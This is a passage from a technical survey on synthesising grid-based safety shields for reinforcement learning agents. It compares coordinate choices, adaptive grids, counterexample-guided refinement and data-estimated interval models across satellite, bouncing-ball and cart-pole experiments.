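With these coordinates, Brorholt and colleagues needed 650 cells instead of 520,000. They compare a synthesis time of 1.3 seconds with 19 minutes, but in their 2023 experiments 19 minutes was the time for 3.6 million cells, so the saving over 520,000 cells is probably smaller. Their results with the tool UPPAAL COSHY allow a cleaner comparison. Synthesis took 218 seconds for 1.43 million cells in height and velocity, and 5 seconds for 1,300 cells in energy and velocity. The second grid's velocity intervals were 1 wide instead of 0.02.

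When the grid used energy and height to describe the ball, the synthesis marked every cell unsafe. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling. In the model, a ball that has just bounced may therefore be falling again, so it can hit the ground many times in a row without rising to where the agent could hit it. The ball loses energy with each bounce, so it eventually stops, however much energy it had at first.

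The satellite has to avoid several round obstacles and stay within two units of the centre. Polar coordinates, which describe a position by its angle and its distance from the centre, suit it because moving ahead leaves the distance unchanged. They reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the synthesis time from 161 seconds to 10. On the rectangular grid, the shield had blocked a large area around the central obstacle. In polar coordinates, this obstacle is a straight band along one edge of the grid, and the blocked area fits it closely.

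The saving is smaller than for the ball because the other obstacles lie away from the centre, so their outlines do not follow the polar grid. Each also has a tail behind it, where the agent will collide unless it moves inwards or outwards in time. The tails need small cells in either coordinate system. For the harmonic oscillator, where square cells of width 1 give an empty shield, the polar grid loses only the cells that touch the single central obstacle.

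### A fitted curve for the cart-pole

Brorholt and colleagues knew of no conserved quantity that would help with the cart-pole, so they derived a transformation from the failed 20 by 20 grid. Their starting point was the rough borders between permitted and forbidden actions after three rounds of the fixpoint iteration. They took the midpoint between the upper and lower borders at each angle θ and fitted a cubic curve through these midpoints:

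c(θ) = −141.7θ³ − 4.55θ

The curve c(θ) gives the angular velocity the pole should have at angle θ. For example, a pole that leans 0.2 radians to one side should be swinging back at about 2 radians per second. The new coordinate is the actual angular velocity minus c(θ), so the slanting band of safe states becomes roughly horizontal.

Stopping after three rounds does not weaken the final shield, because Brorholt and colleagues used those rounds only to choose the coordinates, then ran the complete synthesis on the new grid. A badly fitted curve would have made the shield less permissive, but it would still have been safe.

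The shift also preserves areas, so a cell with the same widths covers as much of the original state space as before. But a grid that follows the band can cover a shorter range of velocities, so smaller cells may account for part of the improvement.

| System | Coordinates | Cells | Decision-tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | horizontal and vertical position | 176,400 | 4,913 |
| Satellite | angle and distance | 27,300 | 544 |
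| Bouncing ball | height and velocity | 520,000 | 940 |
| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 650 | 49 |
| Cart-pole | angle and angular velocity | 900 | 99 |
| Cart-pole | angle and shifted angular velocity | 400 | 32 |

The last column gives the size of each shield after Brorholt and colleagues converted it to a decision tree, a compact set of yes-or-no questions about the state. The transformed shields are still smaller as trees, so their borders are simpler.

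The table does not compare shields of equal permissiveness. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye, so that plots of the two shields looked similar, and neither shield in any pair is more permissive than the other. The monotonicity theorem can't be used to rank them either, because neither grid is a nested refinement of the other. Agents did at least as well under the transformed shields, but their performance doesn't measure permissiveness. A direct comparison would give the permitted share by area in the original coordinates. For the satellite, polar cells far from the centre would need more weight because they cover more area than those near it.

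### How few cells would be enough

UPPAAL COSHY merges the ball's 1.43 million cells into 2,972 rectangles. Starting the synthesis from these rectangles would have produced the same shield. All the cells in a rectangle have the same allowed actions, and each of these actions leads only to controllable cells. The rectangles with allowed actions consist entirely of controllable cells, so the agent can stay in them forever, and every allowed action remains allowed. No other action becomes allowed, because the original grid is a nested refinement of the rectangles.

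The ball therefore needs at most 2,972 well-placed cells in height and velocity, about 480 times fewer than the even grid. But the designer learns where to place them only after solving the fine grid. Methods for uneven grids are designed to find a good placement earlier.

The simplest of these methods keeps all cells identical but changes their proportions. Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017), in *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, fix the volume of a cell and choose the widths that minimise the expected number of transitions. An interval of length s, placed at random on a grid of width η, touches 1 + s/η cells on average. If a cell's successor set has width sᵢ in dimension i, the expected number of successors is therefore the product over all dimensions of

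1 + sᵢ/ηᵢ

Suppose an object moves at constant velocity for one second. A cell 1 metre long and 1 metre per second wide has successors spread over 2 metres, so it leads to (1 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 6 cells on average. A cell 2 metres long and 0.5 metres per second wide has the same area, but leads to (1 + 1.25) × (1 + 1) = 4.5 cells. The second cell leads to fewer because its narrower range of velocities adds less uncertainty about position.

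Weber and colleagues tested this on a double pendulum, which a controller had to swing from hanging straight down to a position with the outer pole upright. An even grid with 118 intervals in each of four dimensions had about 194 million cells. The optimised grid had almost the same number, but divided the outer angle into 378 intervals and each angular velocity into only 67. It had 46% fewer transitions (30.3 billion instead of 55.7 billion) and needed 51% less computing time and 35% less memory. A controller for the task existed only on the optimised grid, which Weber and colleagues attribute to fewer spurious transitions.

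The task included reaching a target, so it does not directly measure a shield's permissiveness. The method also counts all transitions equally, although those near the border of the safe region matter most to a shield. A cell that is long in one dimension may lose more safe states where an obstacle cuts it. The result is still a reason to check default cell proportions. In their running example of a wheeled vehicle, Peper and colleagues use ten intervals in every dimension, so each cell is 5 units long and 4 units wide and spans 36 degrees of heading.

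### Coarse cells with fine cells between them

Another option is to use large cells where they work and small ones elsewhere. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) does this with a stack of grids called layers. The cells in each layer are twice as wide as those in the layer below, and each action lasts twice as long.

Each round of the layered algorithm starts on the coarsest layer and finds the cells from which some action avoids the unsafe states for one step. The algorithm re-examines the other cells on the next finer layer, computing transitions only for that part of the state space, whereas a method with a single grid would discard them immediately. It discards only the states that fail on every layer, and the next round treats these as unsafe. The algorithm stops when a round discards no more states.

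An earlier method by the same team finished the fixpoint iteration on one layer before moving to the next, so it could keep coarse cells only if they formed a controllable set by themselves. The newer algorithm switches layers after every step, so it can also keep a coarse cell whose successors are safe on a finer layer.

In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) compared their method with an earlier one on a DC-DC converter with a safe region 0.4 wide and finest cells 0.0005 wide. The earlier method found controllable cells on layers with cells up to 0.004 wide, and the new one on layers with cells up to 0.032 wide. The new method could use cells eight times as wide because finer ones could fill the gaps between them. With six layers, cells from the two coarsest covered most of the safe region. In a simpler example with circular motion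 around obstacles, the new method was twice as fast.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the layers together make at least as many states controllable as the finest grid alone. The theorem does not cover how many actions are allowed in those states. The controller always uses the coarsest available cell, where an action must be safe from more states and for a longer time. A shield built this way could therefore permit fewer actions than one built on the finest grid. The method also checks safety only at the end of each action, so it checks less often on a coarse layer than on a fine one.

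### Splitting the cells behind a spurious failure

Counterexample-guided refinement first attempts synthesis on a coarse model. If synthesis fails, the opponent has a winning strategy, which answers every choice of the agent with a move towards the unsafe cells. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) calls this strategy genuine if it also works in the real system, and spurious if it exists only because the model is coarse. If the strategy is spurious, the algorithm splits the cells that made it possible and repeats the synthesis.

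The empty shield for the shortened strip [0, 7.5) with cells of width 4 illustrates one round of this loop. In the model, a robot that starts at 0.5 can fall if it moves left and can enter the discarded cell [4, 8) if it moves right. The algorithm then checks both moves against the robot's real motion. Moving left from 0.5 does end in the drop, but moving right leads to 1.5, well short of the discarded cell, so the failure is spurious.

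Only robots in [3, 4) can enter [4, 8) by moving right, so the algorithm splits [0, 4) into [0, 3) and [3, 4). Both new cells are controllable because the robot can move right throughout [0, 3) and left throughout [3, 4). This single split turns an empty shield into one that accepts the start state.

However, the new shield permits only 4 of the 13 safe units, while an even grid with four cells of width 2 permits 8. The robot walks to 3.5 and then moves back and forth between 2.5 and 3.5. The loop ends as soon as the agent has one safe strategy from the start state, so it produces a usable shield with little computation, but not necessarily a permissive one. To give the agent more freedom, the designer has to keep splitting cells or include the task in the specification.

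*Synthesis of Surveillance Strategies via Belief Abstraction* (Bharadwaj, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2017) applies the loop to a robot that tracks a moving target among obstacles on a 5-by-5 grid. The robot must always narrow the target's location to at most five squares. Its model records the set of squares where the target might be, and with 22 possible squares there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, such sets.

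The first model has only two groups of squares, the two left columns and the three right ones. In one failure, the target moves twice, and the model then allows it to be in either group. The algorithm follows the target's possible moves and finds that the target can be on only four squares, which is within the limit. It separates these four from the rest of their groups and solves the game again. After six rounds, the robot has a winning strategy with 11 groups, which allow only 2,048 sets.

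The loop can also show that further refinement would not help. When Bharadwaj and colleagues lowered the limit to two squares, the algorithm needed only one refinement, and four groups, to find a genuine failure that no finer grouping could have prevented.

Other versions differ in how they check a failure and where they split. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (2014) turns the opponent's strategy into a logical formula that has a solution only if the failure is genuine. A solver in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) starts with only the variables in the safety specification and lets all others change arbitrarily. It sorts the abstract states into winning, losing and unknown, and refines the model at the border of the winning states. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision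 Processes* (2008) points out that in a Markov decision process, one spurious failure can force the algorithm to split several merged states at once.

For continuous systems, the loop may never end if the agent cannot stay safe with some margin, because the shield may stay empty however small the cells become.

### When the specification is at fault

An empty shield can also be correct. If the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does, the specification is unrealisable and no grid will produce a working shield. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for short explanations of why a specification is unrealisable.

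In one example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the system responds with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. If the environment chooses 1 and then 2, the system's second y must be strictly between 1 and 2, and no whole number is. This explanation of why the system fails is unconditional, because the environment can fix its moves in advance. In a conditional explanation, the environment's moves depend on what the system has done so far.

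Both unconditional and conditional explanations can show a designer what to change. For a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulence, an unconditional explanation showed that the specification allowed wind too strong for any response to counter. A conditional explanation showed that the specification also allowed the wind to reverse from one step to the next, which is unrealistic. The designer can rule out such wind and try the synthesis again.

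Unconditional explanations are much faster to find. On 16 industrial specifications, the faster of two search methods covered 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Conditional searches over just ten steps took 6 to 89 minutes. But an unconditional search can miss a violation, while a conditional search finds an explanation for every unrealisable safety specification if it looks far enough ahead.

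The faster method translates the specification into one with only true-or-false variables. The translation is realisable exactly when the original is, so every explanation reveals a fault in the specification rather than a side effect of coarse cells. However, the method needs rules written as logical formulas, while UPPAAL COSHY works from a simulator. Brorholt and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why their tool marks a state unsafe.

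Synthesis on a grid already produces most of what such an explanation needs. It removes a safe cell only if every action can lead to a cell already removed. A designer could follow these transitions from the start state to the unsafe cells, then simulate the same actions from the real start state. If no real run follows that sequence of cells, the failure is spurious, and the cells along it are the ones to split.

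## Experiments with interval models estimated from data

An interval in a shield's model can be wide because the merged state contains real states with different risks, or because there are too few samples to estimate the risk precisely. Both make the shield stricter, but smaller cells help only with the first cause and more data only with the second. Both causes are often present in an experiment, so it takes some work to tell which one made the shield block an action.

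### How much data an interval needs

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed dataset. They count how often each action led to each next state and put a margin around the observed frequency:

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

N is the number of times the dataset contains that action in that state, and δ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true probability. A total permitted error is divided among the transitions so that all the intervals hold at once.

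Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and the total permitted error is 10%, so δ is 0.0001. The margin is then 22 percentage points with 100 samples and 2.2 points with 10,000. Reducing it to 1 point requires almost 50,000 samples of one action in one state, and even a spurious risk of 1% per step soon accumulates over successive steps.

The formula used to compute the intervals also affects which actions a shield allows. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are tighter for rare events. If an action never led to a violation in 1,000 trials, the margin above gives an upper bound of about 7% on its risk, while a Clopper–Pearson interval with the same δ gives about 1%. Under a 5% limit, a shield using the margin above may block the action while one using Clopper–Pearson may allow it, even with the same cells and data.

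Smaller cells remove some discretisation error, but on a fixed dataset they add statistical error, so the shield may become stricter overall. Halving the cell width in two dimensions, for example, leaves each cell with a quarter of the samples on average, which doubles the margin.

Merging states reduces the amount of data needed. In one task from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, an agent keeps a media buffer filled while a danger level rises and falls. The buffer affects the reward but not safety, so they drop it from the shield's model. This reduces the number of states from 44,440 to 2,222, so collecting the same number of samples per state and action takes a twentieth of the data.

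Their merged models lose nothing relevant to safety, so any extra blocking in their experiments comes from limited data. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. In a version of Pacman with slippery movement, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. With more samples, the agents' rewards approached those under a shield that used the true probabilities. A shield that used the observed frequencies with no margin for error often broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety estimate used only 15 test episodes per trained agent, which is too few to measure a low failure rate accurately.

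For continuous systems, a program also has to account for states between the samples. It can do this by assuming that a Lipschitz constant limits how much the behavior of nearby states differs, and enlarging the set of possible outcomes to match. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the enlarged set may include transitions that never occur in the data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) suggests that estimating the constant locally, rather than using one for the whole system, could make its safe sets less conservative.

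### A satellite that is safe for two steps but not forever

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) builds a shield for a simulated Earth-observing satellite. The satellite has 35 modes: 32 for photographing different targets, and one each for pointing at the sun, sending data down, and slowing its reaction wheels. Reaction wheels turn a satellite by spinning up or down. The satellite fails if its power drops below 20% or its normalised wheel speed exceeds 1.2.

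Their model describes the satellite with six variables: power, normalised wheel speed, rotation rate around each of three axes, and pointing error relative to the sun. They collected 125,000 samples for each mode from Basilisk, a flight-approved simulator, and trained a model to predict the state one minute later. The model combines a neural network with Gaussian process regression, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

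They then divided the state space into 51,450 abstract states. For each abstract state and mode, they used the learned model to bound the possible next states, allowed for the model's prediction error, and recorded which abstract states the result could touch. Random disturbances widened the result further. Each probability interval therefore combines discretisation error, learning error and real randomness.

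The first safety property required the satellite to remain safe for the next two time steps, with at most a 5% chance of failure. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6% of the abstract states. In another 20.4%, no action met the limit. Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm keeps the least risky action in such states, so the satellite can still act, but without the guarantee. They do not describe the remaining 20%, which may be states that already violate the power or wheel-speed limits.

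In a test of the shield, 1,000 simulated satellites chose random actions for ten orbits. Without the shield, every satellite failed well before the end, usually because it ran out of power. With the shield, all 1,000 stayed safe, which puts the chance of failure within ten orbits below 0.46% with 99% confidence for satellites that act at random.

An orbit at this height takes about 90 minutes, so each satellite made at least 900 decisions. If a satellite had run a 5% risk every two steps, it would almost certainly have failed. The real risk under the shield was therefore far lower than the guaranteed limit.

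The algorithm found no safe action in any state when the satellite had to remain safe forever. The ten-orbit test suggests that the model is too pessimistic, but it cannot prove that permanent safety is possible. Even at a failure rate of 0.46% per ten orbits, the cumulative probability of failure would exceed the 5% limit after about 110 orbits.

Reed and Lahijanian think the choice of variables is the likely cause. The normalised wheel speed measures how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction. For example, a turn might change a wheel's speed by 0.1 in one direction. If the wheel is already spinning that way at 1.15, it speeds up to 1.25 and the satellite fails, but if it is spinning the other way at 1.15, it slows to 1.05. The normalised speed before the turn is the same in both cases, so they stay in the same cell however small the cells become.

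The example also shows why the two-step property could succeed where the permanent one failed. In the model, every turn may speed the wheel up by 0.1. Two turns are therefore dangerous only if the wheel starts above 1.0, but after thirteen turns even a wheel that started at rest may pass 1.2. A real satellite, however, could turn back and forth indefinitely.

More samples would not separate the two satellites either. The model needs the direction of the wheels, or some memory of earlier readings from which a shield could infer it. If the satellite had three wheels, recording a direction for each would multiply the number of cells by eight.

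However, the hidden direction may not explain the whole result. The satellite has a mode for slowing its wheels, which could offset the modelled increase. The grid is also coarse, with 51,450 cells in six dimensions, or only about six intervals per variable. Building the model took 17 hours, about 16 of them before the final step of combining it with the safety property. Halving the cell width in every dimension would produce 64 times as many cells and take about six weeks at the same rate.

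The algorithm itself adds some blocking because, like the pessimistic shields of Heck and colleagues, it assumes that the agent will later make the riskiest choices still allowed.

The method can guarantee permanent safety in simpler cases. For a two-dimensional system with 1,000 samples per mode, it produced shields for staying inside a region forever, with and without obstacles. A million simulated runs of 1,000 steps under each shield had no violations. The satellite result therefore depends on something particular to that model, but the reported runs do not show what. Repeating the synthesis with the learning error set to zero would show whether the data caused the result, and adding wheel directions would test the authors' explanation.

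### Shields that begin without data

The two sources of uncertainty are easier to separate in a finite system. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies five tasks with 202 to 2,000 states. The shield is given every state and every possible transition, but not the transition probabilities. No states are merged, so the intervals reflect only the uncertainty from limited data.

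At first, the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe. The shield normally allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability, even in the worst case. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose worst-case safety is within one percentage point of the best. The agent collects data as it learns, and every 1,000 episodes the program updates the intervals and recomputes the shield.

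During the first 1,000 episodes, the shield relied mostly on this fallback rule. After one or two updates, it used the normal rule most of the time in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, an aircraft had to avoid another plane, whose behaviour took longer to learn because it moved at random. A stricter estimation method, which guarantees the statistical confidence of the intervals, sometimes remained too imprecise in the other tasks as well.

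The fallback can still leave the agent with many choices. It allows all actions if they look equally dangerous, but may allow only one if that one looks slightly safer than the rest. This may be why rewards in three tasks fell after the first update and recovered later, as the agent adapted to a very different set of allowed actions.

A shield based on data can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. An untried action has a wide interval, so the shield blocks it and the interval stays wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. This exception makes training less safe, but without it, agents in two tasks missed better routes.

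Even with the exception, the agent gathers most of its data along routes it already uses. The average error in the estimated probabilities fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards. In the aircraft task, the agent could get stuck on a mediocre route because its well-known risks looked better than the unknown risks of an alternative. About 8% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe.

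In one task, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, it earned an average reward of 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the final policy earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it earned 8.27 and was unsafe in 3.9%. Both shields used the same states and the same rule, so the difference must come from limited data and its effect on exploration.

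More frequent updates made the shield stricter in this task. With an update every 250 episodes, the reward was −2.32 and no episodes were unsafe. With an update every 2,000 episodes, the reward rose to 12.92 and 8.2% of episodes were unsafe. An early shield is based on little data and may confine the agent to the few routes it has tried. This pattern did not hold in every task, and no update interval was best for all five.

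How far ahead the shield had to guarantee safety made an even larger difference. Extending this horizon from six steps to 200 cut the agent's reward from 24.61 to 1.24 and the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%. Some of the blocking over long horizons therefore prevented real failures.

An optimistic shield instead uses the lower end of the risk interval. With a limit of 20%, it allows an action whose risk interval is 10% to 30%. The optimistic shields allowed almost everything at first, which made exploration easier but gave no early safety guarantee.

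### Runs that get stuck

An agent may also be uncertain which state it is in because its cameras or other sensors can misidentify the state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) studied such agents in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state directly. In their interval version, the effects of actions on the state are known, but the probability of each observation is known only to lie within an interval.

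The method starts with a shield for an agent that observes the state perfectly. It then maintains a set of beliefs, each assigning a probability to every possible state. It allows an action only if, under every belief in the set, the original shield would allow it with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

A run counts as a failure if it reaches an unsafe state, and as stuck if the shield blocks every action. It counts as safe if neither happens before a time limit. Runs can get stuck because the belief method, unlike a shield computed on controllable cells, does not check that the agent will still have an allowed action after taking one.

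Scarbro and Mangal compared five ways of tracking the state. The envelope method uses an outer bound on all the beliefs that fit the intervals, and the sampled method tracks 500 of these beliefs. The single-belief method uses exact estimates instead of intervals. Another method uses only the latest observation, and an older one records which states are possible but not how likely they are.

The table gives percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, in that order. The third column uses the threshold with the fewest failures, and the fourth uses the one with the most safe runs. The older method has no threshold to adjust. Each result comes from 200 runs.

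| Task | Method | Fewest failures | Most safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 39 / 1 / 60 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 36 / 1 / 63 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Latest observation | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 64 / 0 / 36 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Possible states only | 9 / 91 / 0 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
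| Obstacle avoidance | Envelope | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 20.5 / 48.5 / 31 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Sampled beliefs | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 21.5 / 46 / 32.5 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Single belief | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 30 / 28 / 42 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Latest observation | 1 / 99 / 0 | 12.5 / 78 / 9.5 |
| Refuelling | Sampled beliefs | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.5 / 81 / 18.5 |
| Refuelling | Single belief | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0.5 / 37.5 / 62 |
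| Refuelling | Latest observation | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |

A low failure rate can mean that the agent stopped early. In the taxiing task, the shield that used only the latest observation reduced failures to 8.5%, but no run finished safely.

In the obstacle task, much of the blocking comes from poor observations. The task has 50 states but only three possible observations, so many positions look the same. At a threshold of 95%, the single-belief shield got stuck in 52.5% of runs even with exact observation probabilities, while the envelope method got stuck in 80.5%. The intervals and the outer bound therefore added 28 percentage points. Limited data cannot explain this increase, because Scarbro and Mangal set the uncertainty in this task by hand.

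The taxiing experiments used data from a real perception system. Raising the intervals' significance level from 1% to 30%, which narrows them, had only a modest effect at thresholds of 70% and 80%. At 90%, the effect was visible but still smaller than that of changing the threshold. Interval width is therefore probably not the main cause of stuck runs here.

The outer bound lowered an action's safety score by an average of about 5 percentage points compared with sampled beliefs. Sampling can miss the worst beliefs, so the bound's true effect may be smaller. A gap of this size can still block an action whose score is just above the threshold.

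In a cart-pole task, every method that could be run finished at least 97% of runs safely and never got stuck. The model divided each of four variables into only three intervals, and the simulated runs used this same finite model. The experiment therefore measured losses from poor perception but could not detect losses from the coarse grid.

### States merged by their observed behaviour

A program can also learn from data which states to merge. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) recorded an agent's actions and observations in grid worlds with slippery tiles and pits. The observations included the terrain type and any neighbouring pits, but not the agent's position.

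The learning algorithm arranges the recorded runs in a tree that branches wherever they differ. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what happened after them. Granularity therefore depends on the data. With few runs, the test may miss a real difference and merge states that should stay separate. As data accumulated, the learned models generally gained states.

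The model uses observed frequencies instead of intervals, so after a wrong merger the shield may allow a dangerous action or block a safe one. During training, the program treats untried actions as harmless so the agent can explore. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose treating them as unsafe.

The shield allows an action if its probability of avoiding a pit for the next two steps is at least 95% of the probability for the safest available action. If the safest action has a 99% chance of avoiding a pit, the shield also allows an action with a 95% chance. If the safest action has only a 50% chance, the shield allows one with a 48% chance. The agent therefore always has at least one allowed action, but the shield sets no fixed limit on the risk.

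In the largest of the worlds with walls, shielded agents consistently reached the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes. Unshielded agents still did not reach it reliably after 30,000. In worlds where the pits were farther from the best routes, the shield made almost no difference.

Merging did not always produce a smaller model. In the three smallest worlds with walls, the learned model had slightly more states than the world had tiles. Different tiles can give the same observation, so the model needs extra states to keep track of how the agent got there. In the larger worlds, the learned model was smaller than the world, and the shield improved learning.

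## Learning experiments and the point where the task is lost

A sound shield keeps an agent safe, but it can also make the agent's task impossible to learn. This can happen in three ways:

- **The start state is not controllable.** The shield permits no action where the agent begins, as in the cruise-control task with cells of width 1.
- **No goal state is controllable.** The agent can move around safely, but the shield blocks every move that might end at a goal. Cells of width 2 do this on the shortened strip [0, 7.5).
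- **No permitted path joins the start to the goal, although both are controllable.** On the full strip with cells of width 4, the robot shuttles between 3.5 and 4.5 and never reaches 6.

Sometimes the safety property, rather than the grid, makes a goal uncontrollable. Suppose a robot has to park in a narrow bay where any further move hits a wall. The synthesis deletes the bay because the robot cannot keep moving safely there. If the task ends when the robot parks, the designer can declare the bay permanently safe.

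A shield can also lower the best possible return without making the task impossible. If the robot on the full strip earned 1 point for reaching 6 and another 3 for reaching 7, cells of width 2 would cut its best possible total from 4 to 1, and more training could not raise it.

Slow learning is a different problem, and a stricter shield can even reduce it. An untrained agent often chooses permitted actions at random at first. The table shows how a robot acting this way performs on the full strip, starting at 0.5.

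| Shield | Fewest steps to reach 6 | Average steps with random choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | falls in six of seven attempts |
| Cells of width 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Cells of width 2 | 6 | 26 |
| Cells of width 4 | never | never |

The width-2 shield is stricter than the width-1 shield, but the robot finds the goal sooner under it because it cannot turn back at 1.5. With cells of width 4, the robot cannot reach the goal at all. So fast learning under one shield is not evidence that a slightly coarser one would also work.

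### A check before training

Before training, a designer can search the cell model for a path to the goal. The search starts in the agent's first cell, follows only permitted actions, and marks every cell they may lead to. An over-approximation has a transition for every real step, so the search finds any real route the shield permits. If no marked cell contains a goal state, no algorithm can learn the task under this shield. The search adds little work because the synthesis has already computed the transitions.

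This check always detects an uncontrollable start or goal, since the shield permits no action in an uncontrollable cell and no action that may lead to one. It also detects a missing path if the controllable cells form separate groups. Suppose two rooms are joined by a corridor 1.5 units wide, with walls at 0.25 and 1.75. If the cells are 1 unit wide, no whole cell fits between the walls, so the synthesis discards the corridor and the search never leaves the first room.

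The task may still be impossible even if the search reaches a goal cell. On the full strip with cells of width 4, a move right from [0, 4) may lead to [4, 8), which contains the goal. The search therefore finds a path, although the real robot only moves back and forth.

Simulation can prove that the task is possible, but not that it is impossible. One permitted run that reaches the goal is enough, and with cells of width 2, moving right six times is such a run.

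To prove that the task is impossible, the designer can repeat the search on a finer grid while keeping the coarse shield's permissions. With the width-4 permissions and cells of width 1, the robot can advance as far as [4, 5) and from there can only return to [3, 4). The search ends without reaching 6, which proves that the task is impossible under these permissions. This requires no new synthesis, and the program computes successors only for the cells it visits.

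The search also gives a lower limit on the number of steps to the goal. If the shortest path in the model is longer than a training episode, the agent cannot finish in time. A model built from sampled transitions can miss real steps, so a missing path suggests that the goal is unreachable but does not prove it.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove a related result for finite models. A shield that only has to keep the agent away from bad states remains valid when the model contains extra transitions. If the shield also has to keep the goal reachable, their guarantee requires the exact set of possible transitions, because an extra one could be the only apparent route to the goal. With the exact set, an agent that keeps trying every permitted action eventually reaches the goal with probability one, though the theorem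 sets no limit on how long this takes.

### Returns under two kinds of grid

In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues trained agents with no shield, with a shield built in the original coordinates, and with one built in transformed coordinates. The satellite's agent receives a reward for each destination it reaches. The ball's agent is penalized for each hit, and the cart-pole's agent receives a penalty of 1 whenever the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from its starting point. The agents in this table all learned in the original coordinates.

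| Task | No shield | Original grid | Transformed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (reward, higher is better) | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball (cost, lower is better) | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Cart-pole (cost, lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The satellite scored 30% less under the rectangular-grid shield than without a shield, and 33% more under the polar one. The rectangular shield may have lowered the score because it blocks a large area around the central obstacle. A destination appears at a random place and moves only after the satellite has reached it. If one appears deep inside the blocked area, the goal becomes uncontrollable and the satellite can earn nothing more in that episode.

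These scores do not account for safety, which makes the unshielded agents look better than they are. An unshielded satellite can fly through an obstacle to reach a destination and still collect the full reward. A ball that has stopped bouncing needs no more hits, and the cart-pole's cost does not depend on whether the pole has fallen over.

Including safety in the reward does not fully solve this problem. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, the agent's reward settled at a reasonable level, but it kept slipping into lava throughout training. An agent that reaches the goal in 90% of episodes and falls into the lava in the other 10% would still average a reward of 0.8 per episode.

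The satellite's scores also depend on how well each agent learned. An unshielded agent can follow any policy that a shielded one can, so its best possible score is at least as high. But the unshielded satellite scored lower than the one with the polar shield, so it had evidently not found its best policy.

The effect of a shield also depended on the coordinates in which the agent learned. For satellites trained in polar coordinates, the rectangular-grid shield lowered the score by only 3%, from 0.917 to 0.889. The same shield had lowered the score by 30% in the earlier case, although it permitted the same actions in both.

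The experiment therefore cannot show how permissiveness affects the return, especially since neither shield in a pair is more permissive than the other. Brorholt and colleagues describe one trained agent for each combination, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. This matters most for the cart-pole, where the costs correspond to 7, 19 and 1 penalties in 1,000 test episodes.

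### When to apply the restrictions

The 2023 cruise-control experiment by Brorholt and colleagues holds permissiveness fixed because it uses the same shield whether shielding starts during training or only afterwards. Training under the shield gave an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 when the shield was added afterwards. Spending another 4,000 episodes tuning the shield's substitute actions to reduce cost closed little of this gap.

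A shield should therefore be in place from the start of training if the agent will have to obey it later. This probably matters more for a coarse shield, which overrules more of what an unrestricted agent has learned. But the timing does not affect whether the task is possible, since the final agent has the same permitted actions either way.

Penalties for unsafe behaviour did not replace the shield. Brorholt and colleagues trained unshielded agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for a violation. Low penalties generally gave the lowest costs but allowed many violations, while higher penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

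Some designers may want to relax an overly strict shield once the agent has learned the basics. Carr and colleagues tested this by removing the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. Averaged over six tasks, agents that never had a shield violated the safety rule in 3,153 episodes. Removing the shield suddenly led to 1,867 violations, while phasing it out led to 27.

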